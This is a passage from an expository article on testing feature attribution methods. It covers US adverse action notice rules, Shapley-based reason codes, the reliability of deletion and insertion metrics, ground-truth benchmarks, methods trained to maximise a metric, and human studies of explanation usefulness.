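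The most dependable approach is to make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a tester needs to find out whether a model responds to one feature. The tester tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one and reports a response if the output ever moves. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and a response means a change of at least ε somewhere in the range, then:

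sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never gives a false alarm. The factor of 2 in the formula is correct only if the largest change happens away from the ends of the range. At an end, half as many values reveal it, so 2ε should be ε. Even then, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, 11 runs detect a response more than 90% of the time.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a watermark of ten pixels with the same settings. If the response occurs only in one corner of the range, the corrected formula gives more than 22 million.

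These figures are for finding any response to any combination of small changes. A developer who only wants to know whether the watermark affects a diagnosis can paint it out and run the model again. This single-step deletion test needs no attribution. The result applies only to that X-ray and that way of painting out the watermark.

### What lenders must tell rejected applicants

US law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give their reasons, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve or correct errors. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives examples of useful reasons, such as a recent change of job or too much existing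 debt.

The detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes an official interpretation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* covers the notices, known as *adverse action notices*:

- Lenders must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- Lenders must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.
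- Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- Lenders may choose their own method of selecting reasons, as long as it gives results similar to either of two examples. One example picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score. The other uses the average for all applicants.

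In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty remains. A 2026 revision of Regulation B also left the notification requirements in place.

Both of the CFPB's example methods assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a traditional scorecard, which adds up points. On a scorecard, removing a factor, adding it to the reference and calculating its Shapley value all give the same number. If factors interact, they have no separate scores, and the lender needs a rule for dividing their joint effects.

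### A Shapley-based procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed such a rule at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference's log odds of default from the applicant's.
3. Divide this difference among the factors by calculating their Shapley values.
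4. Report the factors with the largest values.

If an effect occurs only when two factors act together, the calculation splits it equally between them. With K factors, this takes 2ᴷ runs of the model, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 factors.

They demonstrated the procedure on simulated credit card data with ten features. Their model rejected any applicant whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. The reference had the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a 1.6% probability of default. The table shows how much each group of features contributed to the difference in log odds for two rejected applicants.

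| Group of features | First applicant (29.4% risk) | Second applicant (85.8% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Overdue payments | 0 | 4.476 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation (share of available credit in use) | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Nair and colleagues group highly correlated features because switching them separately can produce unrealistic profiles on which the model is unreliable. The grouping also affects the notice, because three of the features measured overdue payments and would otherwise have taken three of the second applicant's top four places.

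They also required the predicted risk to move in a sensible direction for six of the ten features. For example, more overdue accounts could never lower it. For those six features, this rules out surprises like the one in savings model B, and the lender knows which direction of change helps the applicant without any attribution. The requirement does not rule out flat stretches like the one in model C.

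Nair and colleagues recommend against models built from decision trees because these models' predictions change in jumps. If an applicant pays off part of a debt, the prediction may not change until the balance crosses a threshold. The gradient would not reveal this jump, since it is zero almost everywhere in such a model.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

The first applicant narrowly missed approval. A 25% risk corresponds to log odds of −1.10, and this applicant's log odds were −0.88, so a fall of 0.22 would have been enough. The attribution divides up a much larger gap of 3.24 because the reference is far inside the approved region. It explains why the applicant is riskier than a very safe customer, which is not quite the same as why the lender refused the loan.

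Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know the standard. The CFPB's first example method also uses people who narrowly passed. The argument from the notice's purpose is convincing, but the regulation permits this choice without requiring it, since the second example uses all applicants.

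Nair and colleagues' procedure works with any reference, and they discuss using the nearest point on the boundary. This would show the smallest changes that lead to approval, and the lender could limit them to things the applicant can change. However, the reference would differ between applicants, which is harder to explain to customers, and the boundary is only an estimate.

Staying close to the boundary does not resolve the problem. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a lender that rejects the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each rejected applicant with 50 who narrowly passed. One rejected applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards.

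For the same applicant and model, the feature with the largest contribution depended on the comparison group. It was delinquency when the group was a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and revolving credit when the group was those with delinquency histories more like the applicant's, whose utilisation averaged 27%.

The broad comparison shows how the applicant differs from people who just qualify. The closer one shows what separates the applicant from people who qualified despite similar payment problems. The closer comparison is probably more useful for recourse, because nobody can undo a late payment but many people can reduce a card balance. Even so, the applicant can't tell what to fix from the contribution of revolving credit, because, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, it could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit.

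### Who gets credit for a joint effect

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to question the equal split of joint effects. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. An applicant with all four is therefore 9.5 above the reference.

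The Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting credit history or utilisation alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilisation figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

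Deletion and insertion tests that change only the two named factors disagree about which notice is best:

| Two reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Fall after deletion | Rise after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Utilisation and inquiries | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

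Replacing utilisation with credit history in the second and third rows would give the same results. The deletion test ranks the pair of delinquency and one of the two interacting factors first. The insertion test ranks the pair of delinquency and inquiries first, as do the Shapley values.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 3.5 above the reference. An applicant who follows the Shapley notice and fixes both delinquency and inquiries still scores 4 above it, so the lender refuses again. An applicant who fixes utilisation and delinquency falls to 2.5 and gets the loan. The deletion test is therefore useful to applicants who want to qualify or to find an error in their records that hurt their application.

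The insertion test is useful for checking whether the stated reasons were enough for a refusal. Delinquency and inquiries alone put an otherwise acceptable applicant at 5.5, over the limit. Utilisation and delinquency alone give only 3, so a lender that named just those two would have left out part of what caused the refusal. This check fits the aim of discouraging discrimination, although a sufficient set of reasons can still omit another that contributed.

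Shanklin and colleagues also construct a test that the Shapley notice always wins. It is a form of faithfulness correlation that compares the fall in the score after removing a random group of factors, D, with the share of the notice's factors that are in D. With m factors in all, the probability of choosing a group is proportional to:

1 / [ C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|) ]

Here |D| is the number of factors in the group and C(m, |D|) is the number of possible groups of that size. Among notices of the same length, the one with the largest average Shapley value has the highest correlation. A lender could therefore report a perfect result on a faithfulness test without showing that the notice helps applicants, because the test and the procedure treat joint effects the same way.

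Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither Regulation B nor the purposes of the notice settles how to treat joint effects. Splitting them avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which is sensible if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, but Regulation B does not require that definition. In this example, the simplest remedy is to list all four factors, which the CFPB's guideline of four reasons allows. A lender could also treat credit history and utilisation as one reason worth 4 points, which would then come first.

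Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. Suppose the 4 points apply if *either* the credit history is short or utilisation is high. Correcting just one of these now changes nothing, so both would rank last. The Shapley values are the same as before, but the two tests swap their preferences:

| Two reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Fall after deletion | Rise after insertion |
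|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Utilisation and inquiries | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The applicant can't tell from the attribution whether paying off the card would remove 4 points or none, but the lender can find out by running the model once with the lower balance.

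## Whether the tests agree with each other and with known answers

Someone choosing an attribution method usually has to rely on average scores from deletion, insertion or similar tests. Those scores should be *reliable*, meaning that a slightly different way of measuring the same thing gives much the same result, and *valid*, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used methods from psychological testing to study reliability. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test photographs with gradients, input × gradient, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph and uses no information about the network.

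One study replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each photograph and calculated the AOPC. When the highest-rated pixels were replaced first, input × gradient scored best with average colours and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the lowest-rated pixels were replaced first, the ranking of methods was the same with both kinds of colour, but roughly the reverse of the highest-first ranking. In this lowest-first test, the edge detector scored best and input × gradient scored worst.

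Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives low ratings to large patches of uniform colour, and replacing those patches with average colours lowers a classifier's score only a little. Second, input × gradient and SHAP give some pixels negative values. Removing those pixels should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the photographs, so their scores could hardly rise. On the 1,600 photographs where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat random ordering.

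### Agreement between photographs and between scores

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different photographs gave the same ranking of the methods. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below about 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

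A low alpha means that the methods' average scores are a poor guide to which one will score best on the next photograph. It doesn't necessarily mean that the test is noisy, because some photographs may really be explained better by one method and some by another.

They then correlated pairs of scores across photographs, separately for each method. One score, the *single-pixel correlation*, compares each pixel's attribution with the fall in the model score when only that pixel changes.

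| Scores compared | Lowest and highest correlation among the five methods |
|---|---|
| Highest-first AOPC with average colours and with random colours | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Highest-first AOPC and lowest-first AOPC | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Highest-first AOPC and single-pixel correlation | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Lowest-first AOPC and single-pixel correlation | −0.22 to −0.09 |

In the second row, agreement between the two tests should produce a negative correlation, because a good attribution has a high AOPC when the highest-rated pixels are removed first and a low one when the lowest-rated are removed first. Tomsett and colleagues appear to have correlated the raw scores. If so, the positive values probably mean that some photographs are easier to disrupt than others, whichever pixels are removed first. By the same reasoning, the last row shows weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues treat it as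 a conflict.

The paper covers one network and one dataset, and presents the results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate of how reliable these tests are.

### Comparisons across more tests

Barr (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found the same kind of disagreement among existing faithfulness metrics for classification of tabular data. This left users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation.

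*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that pixel flipping, insertion and deletion tended to rank attribution methods similarly, and that their scores correlated positively with those of metrics that compare attribution values with changes in the output. ROAD, which fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, correlated negatively with this group. If three tests from the same group agree, a researcher may therefore mistake their similarity for independent confirmation.

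*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares 15 attribution methods on nine metrics, using three collections of photographs and two classifiers. The table shows four of the metrics for five of the methods, averaged over the six combinations of classifier and collection. Monotonicity correlation measures how well the order of the attributions matches the order of the changes in output.

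| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gaussian IG | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.358 |
| Flow-IG (PixelDiT) | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.277 |
| Input × gradient | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.375 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.203 |
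| Gradient, absolute value | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 | 0.252 |

Expected Gaussian IG, which Kavak and Wachinger propose, averages integrated gradients over 16 random-noise references. It came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. The metrics disagreed much more about the other methods. The absolute gradient had the worst deletion area of the methods tested on both classifiers, but a better insertion area than Flow-IG, which uses a generative model to draw the path from the reference to the photograph.

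The replacement rule may account for part of Expected Gaussian IG's lead. The tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training photographs, and the method's noise references also average out to a middling grey. The black reference used with integrated gradients doesn't match the replacement colour in this way. The match can't explain the whole lead, because Expected Gaussian IG also did best on two of the three metrics that check whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object, and those metrics don't replace any pixels.

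### Forcing a model to use a known feature

To show that a test is right, researchers need a model for which they already know the correct attribution, because tests can agree with each other and all be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues, who objected to how deletion tests treat an OR, obtain such models by changing the training data:

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other of two classes.
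2. Add a mark, such as a watermark, to the photographs that now have a positive label.
3. Train a classifier on the result.

A classifier that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, the original content of the photographs doesn't help predict the label and the limit is 50%, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using the mark. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall within the area that the mark changes.

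Zhou and colleagues trained 100 bird classifiers in this way, with five kinds of change, including blurring and a shift in hue. About 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there. But the area covered an average of 40% of the photograph, so an attribution spread evenly over the photograph would have scored 40%.

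They did the same with beer reviews, where "the" marked one label and "a" marked the other. The model's accuracy was above 97%, but these articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of its attention.

The attribution methods often recognised a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. Deletion tests probably have the same weakness. If a classifier predicts the negative class because a corner has no watermark, greying out that corner doesn't add one, so the score may not fall even though the corner was the correct answer.

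This experiment evaluated attribution methods, not deletion or insertion tests. It could be adapted to evaluate a test by checking whether the test ranks attributions that highlight the mark above those that don't.

### Setting the weights by hand

The design of a dataset doesn't always determine what a network learns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but ignored the objects in the centre. An attribution that left out those objects would have described the network correctly, but would have been counted as wrong if judged against the design.

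They therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels in each of several colours and outputs which colour is most common. Every pixel of these colours matters equally and the background has no effect, so the correct attribution is known exactly.

They also built a second version whose output is unpredictable when an image contains a colour outside the design, as a trained network's may be when a test gives it unfamiliar images. For both versions, they ranked attribution methods by how well the attributions matched the correct answer, then compared this ranking with the one from each test. *Sensitivity-N*, which is close to faithfulness correlation, checks whether the total attribution of a random set of pixels predicts the change in output when those pixels are removed.

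| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Responds unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

A value of 1 would mean the test ranked the methods correctly. Unfamiliar colours made all three tests worse, and the insertion ranking then had almost no relation to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such tests are unreliable.

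The result for unfamiliar inputs is convincing, but the figures in the first row may understate how well insertion and deletion work. The correct-answer score depends on the sizes of the attributions. An attribution that gives 1 to every relevant pixel and 0.5 to every background pixel ranks the pixels perfectly, but it scores poorly because much of its total is on the background. Insertion and deletion are designed to test only the ranking, so they can't detect this error.

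Success on a hand-built network may not carry over to an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they don't study transformers. They treat failure in their experiment as a warning but think success proves little. Zhou and colleagues' approach is closer to ordinary use because the developer can keep the same architecture and much of the same data. They recommend such a "dry run" before anyone relies on an attribution method. But a watermark that alone determines the label is simpler than most real evidence, which tends to overlap with other evidence.

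### Training an attribution to pass the test

A test score is also less informative if someone has trained the attribution to maximise it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* introduces a method that does this, called Ra-NEM. It trains a second network, the masking network, to rank the pixels of a photograph while the classifier stays unchanged. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a number k at random, up to the number of pixels in the photograph.
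2. Keep the k pixels that the masking network ranks highest, and replace the others with zeros, blurred pixels or random noise.
3. Run the classifier, and adjust the masking network to raise the probability of the classifier's original prediction.

The insertion area is the average of this probability over every possible k:

insertion area = (1/d) × Σₖ p(top k pixels)

Here d is the number of pixels and p is the probability of the original class. A random k therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the area without running the whole test. Each pixel is either in the top k or not, so the method uses a smooth approximation of this choice to train the masking network. After training on 10,000 photographs, Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds to explain a new one, compared with about 13 seconds for RISE.

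The paper compares Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 photographs. Each method's score is the area under its insertion curve, starting from a blurred photograph, minus the area under its deletion curve, with removed pixels set to zero.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier masking network) |
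| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, so rankings with much better scores existed. The paper suggests that Ra-NEM did not find them because its masking network has to predict a ranking from what it learned on other photographs. RISE instead runs the classifier thousands of times on the photograph it is explaining.

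The paper's formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, which is insertion in reverse. The paper treats the two as equivalent objectives because their areas add up to 1 when they use the same replacement. The usual deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and Ra-NEM's training never uses the partial images this produces. A good result on that test is therefore somewhat more independent evidence than a good result on insertion.

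### When one ranking is best at every size

People often look only at the top few features, so they may want the best set of that size. The paper proves that the ranking with the largest insertion area gives the best set at every size if the model meets a *monotonicity* condition:

Tₙ* ⊂ Tₙ₊₁*

Here Tₙ* is the set of n features that gives the highest score when the tester keeps only those features. The condition, which additive models meet, means that the best set of two contains the best single feature, the best set of three contains the best two, and so on.

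When features interact, a single ranking may not give the best set of features at every size. Suppose a model adds 3 to its score if feature A is present and 7 if B and C are both present. The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C.

| Ranking | Insertion curve (0 to 3 features) | Insertion area (average over k = 1, 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 3, 3, 10 | 5.33 |
| B, C, A | 0, 0, 7, 10 | 5.67 |

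The ranking B, C, A has the largest area, although B is worth nothing alone, so a user who wanted the single most useful feature would get the wrong one. The paper acknowledges that monotonicity is probably unrealistic for many models, but argues that training doesn't require it and that anyone who publishes a single ranking implicitly assumes it. This is a fair defence of Ra-NEM against other rankings, but the top of the ranking can still be wrong.

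### What Ra-NEM's high scores mean

Ra-NEM's score is good evidence that its rankings do well on insertion with replacements like those used in training. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE by 0.20 when the test used zeros, by 0.16 with noise and by 0.06 with blurring. Versions trained with only one of the three replacements scored between 0.450 and 0.465 on the standard test, almost as high as the version trained with all three, so training with one replacement also helps to some extent with the others.

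The score is weaker evidence about what the classifier used in the intact photograph. In one example, Ra-NEM highlights the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head, and the paper infers that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. But the outline of a hammer on a blank background still depicts a hammer, so the kept pixels may restore the prediction partly because of the shape they form.

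In another of the paper's checks, replacing 17% of the photograph with zeros in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24% for RISE. This check is closely related to the main score, which also comes from a removal test with zeros.

A different kind of check scrambles the classifier's weights and measures how similar the new maps are to the old ones. Ra-NEM's average correlation was 0.05, which the paper cites as evidence that the masking network hasn't merely learned to outline objects. But the masking network takes the classifier's internal activity as input, and scrambling the weights makes that activity unlike anything in its training data, so its maps could change for that reason alone. Retraining the masking network for each scrambled classifier would make the check more convincing.

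### Choosing settings that favour one method

Researchers can also raise a method's ranking by choosing a favourable version of the test. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that a new replacement rule could reverse a ranking. They also searched 18 versions of the deletion test to find, for each method, the one that most favoured it over its two rivals.

They could make the plain gradient rank first on all four of their datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation on two, and Kernel SHAP on one. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, but its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.8 points to less than half a point.

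The search may have missed some opportunities. When Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged each method's rank over all the settings, the gradient had the worst average on ImageNet, so it cannot have come first in every version. The gradient was the easiest method to present as the winner, but it was the weakest over all four datasets, averaging 0.41, where 0 is best. Layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.29 and Kernel SHAP 0.31.

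A method's average rank depends on which other methods it is compared with, and averaging over all the datasets can hide that it works well on one of them. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the results for each dataset too.

### Whether better scores help people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to decide whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The researchers had altered some of the photographs to fool the classifier.

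| Extra information | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences among the three kinds of map were small enough to be due to chance. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

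Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for the maps. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and correlations for the other combinations of map and dataset ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. All three scores measure plausibility, as how well a map overlaps a box that people drew around the object. The result is therefore direct evidence against using plausibility scores to predict how useful a map is to people, but not against deletion or insertion tests.

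Extremal perturbation provides some indirect evidence about insertion. It searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the predicted class's score as high as possible, which is similar to what the early part of an insertion test measures, but its maps didn't help people with dog breeds. A study of fraud analysts and other reviewers by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that attributions didn't reliably improve accuracy.

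These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful. A map can correctly show that a classifier used a dog's ears without helping someone who can't tell the two breeds apart. A deletion score doesn't measure how much a person already knows, so a developer who wants explanations to improve decisions has to test those explanations with the people making the decisions.

### Controls for a fair comparison

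Defenders of these tests can reply that much of the reported disagreement comes from unfair comparisons. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods use the same reference, path, perturbations and way of scoring partial inputs. Otherwise the methods calculate different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. Sarpong and Commey begin investigating a disagreement by checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

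Tests can also legitimately disagree if they check different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. Comparing versions of a test that should agree is therefore a fairer check of reliability. In Tomsett and colleagues' study, scores from average colours and random colours correlated at 0.57 or higher for every method, which is far from perfect but much better than the agreement between different kinds of test.

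Random ordering shows how much of a score any ranking would get, but it is easy to beat. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector is a useful second control because its maps look like real attributions but contain no information about the model. If a method can't beat the edge detector on a test, that test gives no evidence that the method's maps contain information about the model.

Controls are just as important for checking whether a complicated method is an improvement. Kavak and Wachinger replaced the reference and curved path from a diffusion model with one image of random noise and a straight line. The simpler version was significantly better in 40 of 48 comparisons and never significantly worse. They also discuss DiffIG, a method that steers its paths with a predictor trained on insertion and deletion scores. In DiffIG's own experiments, the method kept 96% to 99% of the best score with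 the steering switched off, so training on the test was not the reason it scored well.

Running a test with several replacement rules shows whether the result depends on a particular rule. This check is useful unless the question being studied requires a specific reference.

Researchers can prevent the kind of search that Wickstrøm and colleagues ran by fixing the model score, replacement rule, batch size and stopping point before they see any results. Bias is still possible, because an experienced researcher may already know which replacement suits a favourite method. Others can challenge such a choice more easily if researchers give a written reason for each setting, based on what the attribution is meant to explain.
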